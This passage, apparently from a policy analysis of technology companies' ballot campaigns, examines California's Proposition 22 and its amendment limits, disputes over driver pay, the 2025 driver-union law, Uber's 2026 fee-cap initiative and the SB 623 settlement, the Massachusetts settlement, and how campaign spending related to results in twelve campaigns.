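The companies' side raised $205.4 million, a record for a California initiative at the time, against $18.9 million for the opponents, who were mostly unions. That is almost 11 to 1, and works out to about $21 per yes vote and less than $3 per no vote. Uber gave $59.5 million, DoorDash $52.1 million, Lyft $49 million, Instacart $31.6 million and Postmates $13.3 million. The list of largest contributions published by the California Secretary of State (2020) shows that Uber, Lyft and Instacart each gave $17.5 million on September 4, 2020, for a combined total nearly three times what the opponents raised in the whole campaign.

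The companies could also reach voters through their own services without buying ads. Uber's app showed riders messages warning of higher prices and longer waits if the measure failed, and riders had to tap through them to continue. Uber also sent messages to drivers. A group of drivers sued in October, arguing that this was political pressure from the company that controlled their income, but a judge refused to issue an emergency order against the messages. DoorDash offered restaurants takeout bags printed with the campaign's slogan, and Instacart asked some of its shoppers to put campaign stickers in customers' orders. The unions had no comparable way to reach people while they were using the services.

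After the August court ruling, Uber and Lyft also said they might suspend service in California. Lyft announced that it would do so on August 20, hours before an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that with employed drivers the company could serve far fewer cities and offer jobs to only a small fraction of its drivers. Voters had no way to check this claim, but the threat was more believable than most because the companies were losing money at the time.

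The California NAACP endorsed Proposition 22, and CalMatters reported that the campaign for it had paid about $85,000 to a consulting firm owned by the organization's president, Alice Huffman. Voters also got mailers designed to look like progressive voter guides, including one headed "Feel the Bern", although Bernie Sanders opposed the measure.

The companies did not control the ballot title. While they were collecting signatures, the petition carried a neutral title about changing employment classification rules, but the one Becerra's office wrote for the ballot began "Exempts App-Based Transportation and Delivery Companies from Providing Employee Benefits". The companies sued, and a judge let the title stand. Their complaint was fair in one respect, since Becerra was suing them over the same question, but the wording was accurate.

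The official voter guide contained claims that were hard to reconcile. The yes side wrote that more than 80 percent of drivers worked less than 20 hours a week, while the no side cited a University of California study in which over 70 percent of Uber and Lyft drivers worked 30 hours or more. Both could be true, because the first figure covers everyone with an account and the second comes from a survey of people out working in San Francisco, which was much more likely to reach full-time drivers. The two sides also disagreed about whether the pay floor and stipends were new benefits or a cut. They were new benefits for contractors but a cut for employees, which the courts had just ruled the drivers to be.

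A voter who wanted drivers to earn more could therefore have voted yes or no. The Washington Post reported on a post-election poll in which about 40 percent of yes voters said they had been trying to help drivers earn a living wage. This is weak evidence of confusion, because it is a single poll of people explaining their past votes. Some of them may have understood the measure and agreed with the companies that many drivers would lose their work if the companies had to employ them.

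Proposition 22 won with 58.6 percent of the vote, more than the polls had suggested. In mid-September the Berkeley IGS Poll had it ahead 39 percent to 36, with a quarter of likely voters undecided. In the poll of October 16 to 21 it led 46 to 42, with 12 percent undecided. Even if all of those undecided voters had voted yes, the total would have been only 58 percent. Undecided voters usually fall back on "no", but that pattern did not hold here. The last two weeks of advertising may have moved people, or the polls may have been off.

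Uber's shares rose about 14 percent the day after the election, adding roughly $9 billion to the company's value. Even after allowing for a rise of about 4 percent in technology stocks generally, the gain was more than 100 times what Uber had given to the campaign.

### Who may change the law afterwards

Proposition 22 let legislators amend it without a new public vote, but only with the support of seven-eighths of each house, which means 70 of 80 members in the Assembly and 35 of 40 in the Senate. Eleven Assembly members or six senators could therefore block any such amendment. AB 5 passed easily with 61 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate, but those totals would have fallen short of both thresholds.

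The clause also required any change to be consistent with the measure's purposes and to further them, and it declared that no change to the section on contractor status could meet that test. Even a unanimous legislature would therefore need voter approval to change that section. Amending bills had to be public in final form for at least 12 business days before either house passed them, compared with the 72 hours that the state constitution requires. The clause applied retroactively to October 29, 2019, the day the companies filed the measure, so that legislators couldn't undercut it with a law passed before the election.

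The drafters then widened the meaning of "amendment" to include any law letting an organization represent drivers over pay or working conditions, although nothing else in the measure dealt with unions. Voters would have had to read deep into the text to learn that the measure made it almost impossible for the legislature to give drivers collective bargaining rights.

Mactaggart's Proposition 24, on the same ballot, set a much lower bar. The table compares the two clauses with the alternatives.

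| | Votes needed in the legislature | What legislators may change |
|---|---|---|
| California initiative with no amendment clause | None would be enough | Nothing without a new public vote |
| Proposition 22 | Seven-eighths of each house | Details that further its purposes; never contractor status |
| Proposition 24 | Simple majority | Anything that furthers consumer privacy |
| Initiative statutes in eleven other states | Usually a simple majority | Anything, including repeal |

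The difficulty of amending a measure matters more when its subject changes quickly. Suppose a measure requires safety tests for any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a year later developers get the same abilities out of smaller models. In California, without an amendment clause, the threshold would stay in place until the next general election at the earliest, and a sponsor would have to pay for a second campaign. A clause like Proposition 22's would formally allow a correction within weeks, but a company that benefited from the loophole could block the correction with the support of only six senators.

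Under a clause like Proposition 24's, a bare majority could lower the threshold, since that clearly furthers the purpose of testing dangerous models. Raising it to spare harmless models would be riskier, because someone could sue on the grounds that the change weakens the law, leaving developers unsure for a year or more which threshold applied. The clause makes the rule easier to tighten than to loosen, though a rule about a new technology is quite likely to need both kinds of correction.

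Where legislators can amend freely, they could raise or lower the threshold in a single session, or abolish it. South Dakota voters approved an ethics and campaign finance measure in November 2016, and the legislature repealed it the following February.

Some rules can also adjust automatically. Proposition 22's pay floor rises with the minimum wage, and its mileage rate follows inflation, so the rate rose from 30 cents to 35 by 2024 without any vote. This works for prices because they have an official index, but no such index exists for how dangerous an AI model is. A ballot measure on that subject would therefore probably need to leave the details to an agency, as Proposition 24 did with automated decisions.

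Proposition 22 was very hard to amend, which helped the companies that wrote it because it already contained the terms they wanted. Sponsors of a safety measure have a harder choice, because limits on amendment that stop lobbyists from weakening the law also make drafting mistakes hard to fix.

### What drivers earned

Several groups have tried to measure pay under Proposition 22, and their answers run from about $6 an hour to more than $37.

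The lowest estimate comes from drivers themselves. Between October and December 2021, 55 drivers recorded more than 12,000 rides as they happened, according to Rideshare Drivers United's *Driver-Led Prop 22 Pay Study* (2022). The group worked with PolicyLink, a research and advocacy institute, where McCullough, Dolber and colleagues compared drivers' pay with what they would have received as employees. After expenses and lost benefits, the average was $6.20 an hour. Uber called the study "deeply flawed" and said tens of thousands of its California drivers had earned $30 an hour on the same dates, but GOBankingRates pointed out in *Uber & Lyft Drivers Are Making $6.20 an Hour* that Uber's figure left out expenses. Uber had a point about the sample, though, because 55 volunteers recruited by an organization that opposed the measure are a weak basis for a statewide average.

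The companies' preferred figures are based on far more data. The UC Riverside Center for Economic Forecasting and Development (2022), which Thornberg directed, used records supplied by the companies and found that average pay with tips exceeded $30 per engaged hour in every metropolitan region of the state. The statewide average was $34.46, according to the release from Protect App-Based Drivers and Services. In January 2025 Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2025) put the average at $37.40 for 2023, citing the Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm with no connection to UC Berkeley's labor researchers.

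That last figure can be roughly checked against others in the same release. Drivers earned nearly $10 billion in total, which at $37.40 an hour is about 267 million hours. They completed nearly 710 million trips and deliveries over the same period, so each took less than 23 minutes on average, including the drive to the pickup. The hours can therefore hardly include much waiting.

The most careful independent study of driver pay is *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024). It uses records from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their income, covering 1,088 drivers and 52,370 trips in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston, Chicago and Seattle over two weeks in January 2022. It counts all working time, including waiting and driving back from remote areas, and subtracts vehicle expenses. It also calculates an "employee-equivalent"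 wage, which accounts for the payroll taxes and benefits that an employer would have covered.

| Median per working hour, after expenses | California, without tips | California, with tips | Other cities, without tips | Other cities, with tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride drivers | $7.12 | $9.09 | $10.64 | $12.94 |
| Delivery drivers | $5.93 | $13.62 | $0.48 | $9.87 |

California's minimum wage for large employers was $15 an hour at the time. By this measure, most drivers earned less than an employee would. Ride drivers earned even less, the equivalent of $7.63 an hour in employee pay, including tips.

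Sixty-six percent of DoorDash drivers and 48 percent of Uber Eats drivers got top-up payments because their pay had fallen below the floor, compared with only 5 percent of Uber's ride drivers. Excluding tips, the delivery drivers earned far more than delivery drivers elsewhere. Uber's ride drivers earned less than ride drivers in the other cities, but that comparison doesn't show that Proposition 22 lowered their pay, since Seattle had its own pay standard and the cities differ in many other ways.

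The Berkeley sample covers two weeks in January 2022, at the height of the Omicron wave of COVID-19, which may not have been typical. It also leaves out anyone who worked less than 10 hours in those two weeks. UC Riverside found that two-thirds of drivers spend fewer than five hours a week on a given platform, so the sample omits many of the people the companies describe as typical and is more likely to include people who depend on the work for a living.

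Most of the gap between the two sides' pay figures disappears when both count the same hours. If drivers are engaged 60 percent of the time, the companies' $34.46 per engaged hour works out to $20.68 per hour logged in. Subtracting $10 for 20 miles of driving, as in the earlier example, leaves $10.68, which falls between the Berkeley medians with tips for ride and delivery drivers. The main dispute is whether waiting counts as work, as it would have under AB 5 but does not under Proposition 22.

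Jacobs and colleagues cite several surveys in which only about 10 percent of drivers had received the health stipend. CalMatters reported in 2024 that no state agency was enforcing the measure's guarantees.

### A union for contractors

On August 29, 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) announced a deal to let the state's roughly 800,000 ride-hailing drivers form a union while remaining contractors. Uber, Lyft and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which had led the fight against Proposition 22, supported it. In return, the companies got a second bill, SB 371, as the law firm Proskauer explains in *Fast Tracking Union Representation*. The bill cut the insurance the companies must carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured motorists from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident.

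Both bills could pass by ordinary majority. An appeals court had struck out the Proposition 22 clause that treated union representation as an amendment, in a case covered in a later section. LegiScan's *CA AB1340* (2025) records a 60 to 15 Assembly vote for the bargaining bill, ten votes short of what the original clause would have required. Proposition 22 required ride companies to carry only the insurance specified in the Public Utilities Code, which the legislature was free to change.

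The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) sets up bargaining for the whole industry at once. A union that signs up 10 percent of active drivers gets their contact details. A union with 30 percent can become the representative of all drivers without an election, unless enough drivers object or a rival union shows similar support. Among drivers who gave at least 20 rides in six months, the active ones are those who gave the median number or more. Signatures from about 15 percent of drivers with at least 20 rides can therefore be enough for a union to represent all drivers. The bill doesn't cover couriers for DoorDash or Uber Eats.

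The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025) quotes a business coalition calling the thresholds undemocratic and a threat to drivers' privacy. Rideshare Drivers United, the rival organization that had produced the $6.20 study, objected that drivers would be shut out of decisions and that the bill would legitimize "company-controlled representation".

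Proposition 22 still limits what the union can win. No agreement may lower the measure's guarantees, change drivers' status or take away their freedom to choose when to work, and each company keeps exclusive control of its pricing and algorithm. If talks fail, either side can ask for mediation and then arbitration. The arbitrator's decision binds the companies on a set list of subjects, including paid leave, drivers' appeals against removal from an app, and the information drivers see about each trip. On earnings above the Proposition 22 floor, the arbitrator can only recommend terms, which the companies may refuse.

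The state's Public Employment Relations Board certified the California Gig Workers Union on September 9, 2026. KQED reported that its organizers include Hector Castellanos, the Uber and Lyft driver whose name is on the lawsuit against Proposition 22. Kreidler (2026), in *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification*, doubted that the union would get a first contract soon, noting that Amazon and Starbucks workers voted for unions and still have no contract.

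The comparison holds only in part, because California's arbitrator can impose terms that federal labor law leaves to the parties. If bargaining started right after certification and the companies used all the time the law allows, an award would come around October 2027, and the board's review could run into early 2028. The award could give drivers paid leave and a fair hearing before they lose access to the app. The drivers who spoke to Leathley for *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (2026) were mostly worried about their shrinking share of each fare, which the companies can still refuse to raise.

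## Rival measures and settlements: Uber in California, drivers in Massachusetts

On October 3, 2025, five weeks after Uber and the Service Employees International Union announced their truce over drivers' unions, Uber filed another California initiative. It would have limited what people hurt in car crashes could recover for medical care and what they could pay their lawyers. The state's trial lawyers responded with rival measures, filed to defeat Uber's or negotiate its withdrawal. Both sides collected enough signatures for the November 2026 ballot, and on June 25, 2026 both withdrew in exchange for a bill, SB 623. No other technology campaign has come as close to a ballot fight over liability, meaning who pays when a company's service injures someone.

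### How a fee cap limits liability

Few people hurt in a crash can pay a lawyer by the hour. Most sign a contingency fee contract, under which the lawyer gets a share of the money if the client wins or settles, and nothing otherwise. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's analysis of Uber's measure, *A.G. File No. 2025-022* (2025), the share is usually about a third, and lawyers generally pay the costs of the case up front. Lawyers therefore have to weigh the likely fee against those costs and the risk of losing when they choose cases.

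A case is worth taking if the lawyer's expected fee is more than the cost of the lawyer's time. The expected fee is the amount recovered after costs, times the lawyer's share, times the chance of recovering anything. Cutting the share from a third to a quarter therefore raises the smallest recovery that makes a case worth taking by a third. With invented figures of $6,000 for the lawyer's time and an 80 percent chance of success, that minimum rises from $22,500 to $30,000.

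Uber's measure would have made that cut by requiring that clients keep at least 75 percent of what they recovered after costs, in every motor vehicle case in the state, whether or not an Uber was involved. Kurt Oneto's *Protecting Automobile Accident Victims from Attorney Self-Dealing Act* (2025), the text that Uber's lawyers filed, puts the average car crash settlement at under $30,000. In the example, the average case would no longer be worth a lawyer's time. The injured person would keep the same legal rights but have nobody to enforce them, so the defendant's insurer could offer very little.

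The Legislative Analyst expected lawyers to turn down some cases for this reason. It estimated that the courts would probably save millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly because people would file fewer lawsuits. Consumer Watchdog (2025), an advocacy group that has followed fee proposals for four decades, wrote to the attorney general that a large body of research shows that fee limits make it harder for injured people, especially those with low and moderate incomes, to find a lawyer.

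Uber's campaign spokesperson, Nathan Click, countered in *California Is Latest Battleground In Defining Access To Justice* (Lowrey, 2026) that some state laws and the federal law on suits against the government already cap these fees without dire results. The measure's text also claims that only about 1 percent of car crash cases go to trial and that many settle quickly with little legal work. Where that is true, *T* is small, the lawyer would still take the case for a quarter, and the client would keep more. So a cap helps people with easy claims and hurts people with small or doubtful ones. How many people fall into each group depends on lawyers' hours and odds of winning, which law firms know but voters don't.

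The other half of the measure dealt with medical bills. A crash victim without good insurance can often get treatment on a medical lien, a contract to pay the doctor out of any settlement. If the settlement is too small, the patient usually owes the rest. Uber argued that lawyers send clients to doctors who overcharge, because bigger bills lead to bigger settlements and bigger fees. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, later conceded part of this in a letter supporting SB 623, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.B. No. 623 Umberg & Papan. Automobile accidents* (2026). The association acknowledged that lien treatment can lead to bills well above the usual price, and that investors buy liens at a discount and then try to collect the full amount.

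Uber's measure would have limited what victims could recover for unpaid medical bills to 125 percent of the Medicare rate, with fallback formulas where Medicare has no rate. Victims would also have needed "clear and convincing evidence" that the treatment was necessary, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. Similar price limits would have applied to future care.

The two halves of the measure compound each other's effect on the lawyer's fee. A hypothetical case might be worth $30,000, with $20,000 for a lien bill and $10,000 for lost wages and pain. If 125 percent of the Medicare rate comes to $6,000, the case would be worth $16,000, and the lawyer's fee would drop from $10,000 to $4,000.

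The lawyer's fee might have dropped to nothing. Under the measure's text, medical expenses are not among the costs deducted before the client's 75 percent is calculated. Consumer Watchdog and the lawyers read this to mean that the doctor's bill would have to come out of the lawyer's quarter, which in the example would not cover it. Uber insisted that the client would pay the doctor. Nora Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who opposed the measure, told LAist's *Uber ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors* that the language was "pretty convoluted" and wondered why a company with so many good lawyers hadn't made it clear. A lawyer who guessed wrong would have forfeited the whole fee and committed a misdemeanor, so the doubt alone would have put some lawyers off taking these cases.

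Because the measure was a constitutional amendment, legislators could not have cleared this up without another statewide vote.

Click said that Uber would not directly benefit. But LAist also reported that Uber executives had been telling investors about "legal abuse" and the company's efforts in several states to lower its legal and insurance costs. Ride-hailing companies carry large insurance policies, which makes them frequent targets of crash lawsuits.

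The measure proposed that accident victims keep more of their own money, which Engstrom said gave it a "bumper sticker quality". It did not ask voters to excuse Uber from anything. The same method would work for any company whose likely plaintiffs depend on contingency lawyers, including AI companies sued over what a chatbot told someone.

### The lawyers' answer

The Consumer Attorneys set up the Alliance Against Corporate Abuse, a committee that raised more than $50 million in two months, according to *CAOC is fighting back against the Uber initiative*, by the association's political director (Tratten, 2026). The committee filed three measures. One was a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden laws that interfere with people's choice of lawyer, and would have voided Uber's measure if voters approved both. Another would have made ride-hailing companies responsible for all harm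 their drivers cause. The third was on sexual misconduct, and the lawyers used it as a bargaining chip.

The lawyers drew on a New York Times finding that Uber had received a report of sexual assault or misconduct almost every eight minutes between 2017 and 2022. Olson Remcho's *Sexual Assault Against Rideshare Passengers and Drivers Prevention and Accountability Act* (2025), the measure filed by the committee's law firm, would have made ride-hailing companies "common carriers", which, like bus lines and taxis, owe passengers the highest degree of care.

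The lawyers' measure would also have made the companies pay all damages when a driver assaulted a passenger, whether the driver was an employee or a contractor. A business is usually not liable for an independent contractor's wrongdoing, so Proposition 22 had helped the companies limit their liability as well as their labor costs. The lawyers' measure would not have changed the drivers' status, but it would have removed that protection for sexual misconduct, which it defined broadly enough to include unwelcome remarks that create a hostile environment.

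Companies would have had to fingerprint drivers every year and publish monthly counts of reported incidents. If a company's software rated a driver as a risk, the company would have had to show the passenger that rating before the match. The last rule is unusual because it would have turned an internal prediction into a warning to passengers. A company could have avoided it by not making the prediction.

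Uber's campaign called the rival measure a "cynical ploy" to defeat Uber's own, ArcaMax reported. That was probably a fair description of the motive, but the measure could not have defeated Uber's. Uber's text exempted sexual assault claims, and each text conflicted only with other measures on its own subject. If voters had passed both, both would have taken full effect. The lawyers would have lost their fees, and Uber would have taken on a large new liability.

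The measure was useful to the lawyers because it made going to the ballot riskier for Uber. To apply the bargaining model from the 2018 privacy fight, suppose that Uber's own measure was worth $100 million to the company, had an even chance of passing and would take another $30 million in campaign spending. Going to the ballot was then worth $20 million, and Uber should have refused any bill worth less. If a rival measure also had an even chance and would cost Uber $80 million if it passed, going to the ballot was worth minus $20 million, and Uber should have accepted a bill that left it up to $20 million worse off than no law. These numbers are also invented, but a rival measure that could hurt Uber would make it more willing to settle whatever the exact figures.

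Uber had earlier had a similar dispute in Nevada, where it backed a measure to cap contingency fees at 20 percent. The state's supreme court found the measure's description "misleading and confusing", and Uber and the lawyers there later agreed on a bill about insurance liability.

### Eight days in June

Uber submitted 1,379,002 signatures, of which a sample check projected 1,022,128 to be valid, 17 percent more than a constitutional amendment needed. The lawyers submitted 1,180,407 for their statute, of which 719,603 were projected to be valid, 32 percent more than it needed. According to Ballotpedia's *California voters will decide on dueling initiatives backed by Uber*, the source of these counts, the state announced on June 17 that both measures had enough signatures. The two sides announced their deal the next day, after months of negotiation.

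By then the Consumer Attorneys had raised about $77 million and Uber had committed about $78 million, and both had bought Super Bowl advertisements. CalMatters' *Newsom signs law that lets Uber, attorneys avoid ballot measure fight* (2026) estimated that a full campaign would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The deal needed a bill that could pass within a week. Senator Thomas Umberg had one, SB 623, which had cleared the Senate in January after hearings in the committees on veterans and on taxation. On June 22 legislators replaced its contents with the settlement. Under the state constitution's 72-hour rule, they could first vote on it on Thursday, June 25, and the deadline to withdraw the measures was 5 p.m. that day. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026) lists Uber and the Consumer Attorneys as the bill's source and describes it as the terms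 they negotiated. That Thursday, the Assembly passed the bill 75 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB623* (2026). The Senate also passed it unanimously, Governor Newsom signed it, and the proponents withdrew both measures the same day.

| | Wanted, or stood to lose | Result under SB 623 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Lawyers' fees capped at 25 percent in all crash cases | No cap |
| Uber | Recovery for unpaid medical bills limited to 125 percent of Medicare rates in all crash cases | A much looser limit, for lien treatment in cases against ride-hailing and delivery companies and their drivers |
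| Uber | No financial ties between lawyers and the doctors they recommend | Mostly granted, in the same cases |
| Trial lawyers | Companies liable for drivers' sexual misconduct | Not granted |
| Trial lawyers | Yearly fingerprint checks of drivers | Yearly background checks and a longer list of disqualifying crimes |
| Trial lawyers | Monthly public reports, and warnings about risky drivers | Not granted |
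| Medical providers (not at the table) | No limits on lien bills | Limits, and new duties to disclose |
| Victims of other crashes (not at the table) | Continued access to lawyers and lien treatment | No change |

Uber conceded a lot on the medical limit. SB 623 sets it at the 70th percentile of billed charges for the same service in the same area, as recorded in the FAIR Health database, which means that 70 percent of bills do not exceed it. Billed charges are list prices and tend to be far higher than what Medicare pays, so the new limit affects only the more expensive providers. A plaintiff can ask the judge to lift the limit for an exceptionally rare or specialized treatment, but if the request fails, the plaintiff has to pay the other side's legal costs for opposing it.

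The bill did give Uber some useful provisions. Any amount above the limit is void, and the jury never hears about it. An investor who buys a lien can collect no more than the purchase price. Doctors may have to state under oath roughly how many patients a law firm has sent them in the past two years. The bill also lets ride-hailing companies match women passengers with women drivers despite the state's civil rights law, and this protection covers lawsuits already in progress. Neither ballot measure included the matching provision.

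The lawyers gave up most of what they had told voters they were fighting for. The companies' liability for assaults stayed as it was. Takhar (2026), the association's legislative counsel, called ride safety "the crux" of the sexual assault measure in *SB 623*, published in the August 2026 issue of the association's magazine. She pointed to the annual background checks and to AB 2155, a separate new law that writes the federal ban on forced arbitration of sexual assault claims into California law. In the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blesses Uber ballot measure truce*, the association's president, Douglas Saeltzer, said, "They were waiting for us to blink and we didn't," which is accurate on fees.

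### Who was missing

Doctors who treat crash victims had organized against Uber's measure through a committee called Providers for Patient Care, which had raised about $5 million by early 2026. But they had no measure of their own to withdraw, so the lawyers could settle without them. SB 623 limits what the doctors may collect and makes them disclose their financing. The doctors did not respond when CalMatters asked about the deal. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote on June 23 that it knew of no opposition, but that opponents might not have had time to come forward because the deal had been in the bill for only a day.

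People hurt in crashes unrelated to an app benefited from the settlement without taking part in it, because Uber's proposed limits would have applied to them and SB 623 does not. Most news reports describe the new law as covering crashes in ride-hailing cars, but according to the committee's summary, it applies to any claim against a ride-hailing or app-based delivery company or one of its drivers. That would include a claim by a pedestrian hit by a courier.

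Consumer Watchdog, which had opposed Uber's measure, said that the deal "strikes a fair balance" and would not harm the average Uber rider, who has health insurance. Riders without health insurance are the ones who need liens, and some of them may find it harder to get treatment once the limits start to apply in 2027.

### Massachusetts

Uber and Lyft had made a comparable trade with a state attorney general two years earlier. In July 2020 Maura Healey, then attorney general of Massachusetts, sued both companies for misclassifying their drivers as contractors. In 2021 the companies, together with DoorDash and Instacart, proposed an initiative modeled on Proposition 22. The state's highest court kept it off the 2022 ballot because it combined unrelated subjects. The companies returned in 2023 with several versions, some with benefits for drivers and some without, in case the court rejected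 one.

In Massachusetts, proposed statutes go to the legislature before the ballot. The legislature did not act on the companies' proposals, so the companies had to file a second, smaller batch of signatures by early July 2024. Meanwhile the lawsuit, which Healey's successor, Andrea Campbell, had taken over, went to trial in May. If Campbell won, the companies might owe years of back pay and have to treat drivers as employees, but the law she was suing under would no longer protect drivers if the companies won at the ballot.

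On June 27 the court cleared the new proposals for the ballot, and the same day the companies settled. They agreed to pay $175 million, most of it to current and former drivers. Uber's share was $148 million. They guaranteed drivers $32.50 an hour, with yearly increases, for the time between accepting a ride and finishing it. Drivers also received paid sick leave, accident insurance and, if they drove enough, help with health insurance. The companies dropped their ballot proposals and went on treating drivers as contractors, though the settlement left open whether the law allowed that.

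The pay floor was better than Proposition 22's, but it shared the weakness of ignoring waiting time. A driver engaged for 60 percent of logged-in time is guaranteed $19.50 per logged-in hour, before vehicle costs. Proposition 22's formula would guarantee $15, using the $15 Massachusetts minimum wage and the 14 paid miles from the earlier example.

The unions were not party to the settlement, so their separate measure, Question 3, stayed on the ballot. It gave ride-hailing drivers the right to organize and bargain as contractors, and voters approved it in November 2024 with about 54 percent. A union in Massachusetts can demand a list of drivers once it has signed up 5 percent of the active ones and can represent them all with 25 percent, lower thresholds than the 10 and 30 percent that California's legislature set a year later. Uber and Lyft thus ended up with a union law despite settling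 with the attorney general. In California, the lawyers controlled every measure aimed at Uber, so one agreement could end the whole fight.

### What a settlement needs

In both states the companies had already shown they could reach the ballot, and the other side had a threat of similar weight. That threat doesn't have to be a ballot measure; Campbell's was a trial. Each negotiation also had a date after which nobody could withdraw a measure, or after which continuing would cost much more. And in each, an official was willing and able to give the companies something. Without such an official, the other conditions are not enough for a settlement, as the sponsors of California's billionaire tax found when Newsom would not accept any version of it.

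Uber also had a possible route through Congress. Mass Transit reported in June that Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, had added language to a federal highway bill that would free ride-hailing companies from liability for most harm their drivers cause, except in cases of gross negligence or crime. The House had not yet voted on it. A company that may soon get what it wants from Congress can ask a state for less, or wait.

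Critics object that this kind of lawmaking rewards whoever can pay for signatures. Consumer Watchdog said Uber was paying about $3 per signature, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Don't Sign Uber Ballot Petition Warns Consumer Watchdog Waives Injured Rights* (2025). At that rate, Uber's signatures cost about $4 million, a twentieth of its campaign fund. That is a modest sum for a large company, but few groups of drivers or assault survivors have it. In this case, lawyers argued the survivors' cause, then gave up most of it to avoid a fee cap. Legislators had three days to consider a text that two private parties had written, and none voted against it.

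Defenders of these deals reply that both settlements were narrower than the measures they replaced. This is clearly true of SB 623. In *California Enacts SB 623, Avoids Ballot Fight on Personal Injury Recovery*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Balestrieri, Rich and colleagues (2026) concluded that the law largely preserves the existing business of injury law. SB 623 is also an ordinary statute, so legislators can fix it next year. The claim is true of Massachusetts too, where the companies wanted contractor status written into law and got only an end to the lawsuit.

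But comparing a settlement with the measure as filed makes the process look better than it is, because the sponsor chooses the starting point. A company that expects to settle has reason to file a sweeping measure, which makes almost any compromise look moderate. A better comparison is with what the legislature would have passed if nobody had filed anything. In Massachusetts, it would apparently have passed nothing on driver pay, so the drivers gained. In California, Uber had won its cut in insurance requirements the year before without an initiative, though it had to support a bargaining law in return. It might have got some limit on medical liens the same way, but it would probably have had to argue for it in committee with the doctors present.

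## Whether the side that spends more wins

The results of technology campaigns since 2012 only loosely support the idea that money changes votes. One side clearly outspent the other in ten of the twelve campaigns below, and the bigger spender won six of the ten. People raise large sums because they expect the money to change votes. Uber and the trial lawyers, for example, had about $155 million between them when they settled in June 2026.

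### Twelve campaigns

The table covers ballot fights in which technology companies, or people who made their fortunes in them, paid for at least one side. It also includes three "right to repair" measures, which gave car owners and independent mechanics access to cars' diagnostic systems and data. The 2026 figures come from California's campaign finance regulator, which adds up the largest contributions to each campaign (FPPC, 2026). Most of the older figures are approximate.

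| Campaign | For Yes | For No | Bigger spender | Who defended the existing rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts right to repair (2012) | Little after a July compromise | Little after a July compromise | Neither | No side | Passed, about 86% |
| San Francisco Proposition F, limits on short-term rentals (2015) | Under $1 million | Over $8 million (Airbnb) | No, at least 8 to 1 | No side | Failed, about 45% |
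| Austin Proposition 1, looser rules for ride-hailing (2016) | Over $8 million (Uber, Lyft) | Under $200,000 | Yes, over 40 to 1 | No side | Failed, 44% |
| Jersey City, limits on short-term rentals (2019) | About $1 million | About $4 million (Airbnb) | No, about 4 to 1 | No side | Passed, about 69% |
| Massachusetts right to repair (2020) | About $25 million | About $26 million | Neither | No side | Passed, 75% |
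| California Proposition 22, drivers as contractors (2020) | $205.4 million | $18.9 million | Yes, 11 to 1 | No side in law, Yes side in practice | Passed, 58.6% |
| California Proposition 27, online sports betting (2022) | About $170 million | About $240 million | No, 1.4 to 1 | No side | Failed, 18% |
| California Proposition 30, income tax for electric cars (2022) | About $50 million (mostly Lyft) | Roughly half as much | Yes, about 2 to 1 | No side | Failed, 42.4% |
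| Maine right to repair (2023) | About $5 million | Very little | Yes, by far | No side | Passed, about 84% |
| California Proposition 40, billionaire tax (2026) | $32.4 million | $169.8 million | No, 5 to 1 | No side | Failed, 47.2% |
| California Proposition 41, audits for special taxes (2026) | $59.0 million | $33.4 million | Yes, 1.8 to 1 | No side | Failed |
| California Proposition 42, ban on wealth taxes (2026) | $159.4 million | $33.4 million | Yes, 5 to 1 | Yes side, in effect | Passed, about 51% |

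The results for the three 2026 measures are Associated Press counts. The secretary of state has until December 11 to certify the official results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026). One union committee campaigned for Proposition 40 and against Propositions 41 and 42, so its $32.4 million appears in all three rows.

Spending on a No vote looks somewhat more effective than spending on a Yes vote. The bigger spender won three of the four campaigns where it wanted a No, and three of the six where it wanted a Yes. But if the six wins had fallen at random among these ten campaigns, the bigger spenders who wanted a No would have won at least three of their four campaigns 45 percent of the time. No is also the usual result, since most California initiatives that reach the ballot fail.

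The losses are more informative than the totals. In 2015 Austin's city council required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft petitioned for a vote to replace that rule with a looser one, and spent more than $200 per yes vote. They lost and shut down service in the city within two days. They returned a year later, when the Texas legislature replaced local rules with statewide ones that did not require fingerprints. Airbnb also forced a vote in Jersey City on limits the council had just passed, and lost by more than two to one.

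Lyft's loss in 2022 was different because the company was backing a popular cause. Proposition 30 would have added 1.75 percentage points to the tax on income above $2 million and spent most of the money on electric vehicles and chargers. California was already requiring ride-hailing companies to move to electric cars, so Lyft stood to gain from the subsidies. Governor Newsom appeared in ads accusing Lyft of using the measure to get taxpayers to cover its costs. Voters also rejected an online sports betting measure that year. Betting companies funded the campaign for it, and Native American tribes, which run the state's casinos, outspent them. Coronado Times' *California Election Results* listed both measures among the "pricey campaigns" that failed.

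Right to repair won by huge margins whether its opponents spent a great deal or almost nothing. In 2020, carmakers spent about $26 million against it, including on ads warning that the measure would help stalkers find their victims, and got 25 percent of the vote. It probably helped supporters that parts retailers and repair shops could match the carmakers' spending, and that most car owners have paid for a repair.

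Two of the three Yes campaigns that won with the bigger budget, Propositions 22 and 42, promised voters that things would stay as they were, with rides still available and savings untaxed. Voters can see a measure as the cautious choice even when it changes the law. But Uber and Lyft made much the same promise in Austin and lost.

Twelve campaigns can't settle the question, and these twelve are not a random sample. They drew attention, often because someone spent a very large amount. The three 2026 measures are nearly a single campaign, and disputes that ended in a deal, like the 2018 privacy initiative and Uber's fee cap, are missing. In the bargaining model from the privacy fight, disputes reach voters when the sides disagree about the odds of winning or when the stakes far exceed the campaign costs. Lessons from such unusual contests may not apply to a measure that a company could have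 settled cheaply.

### The billionaire tax

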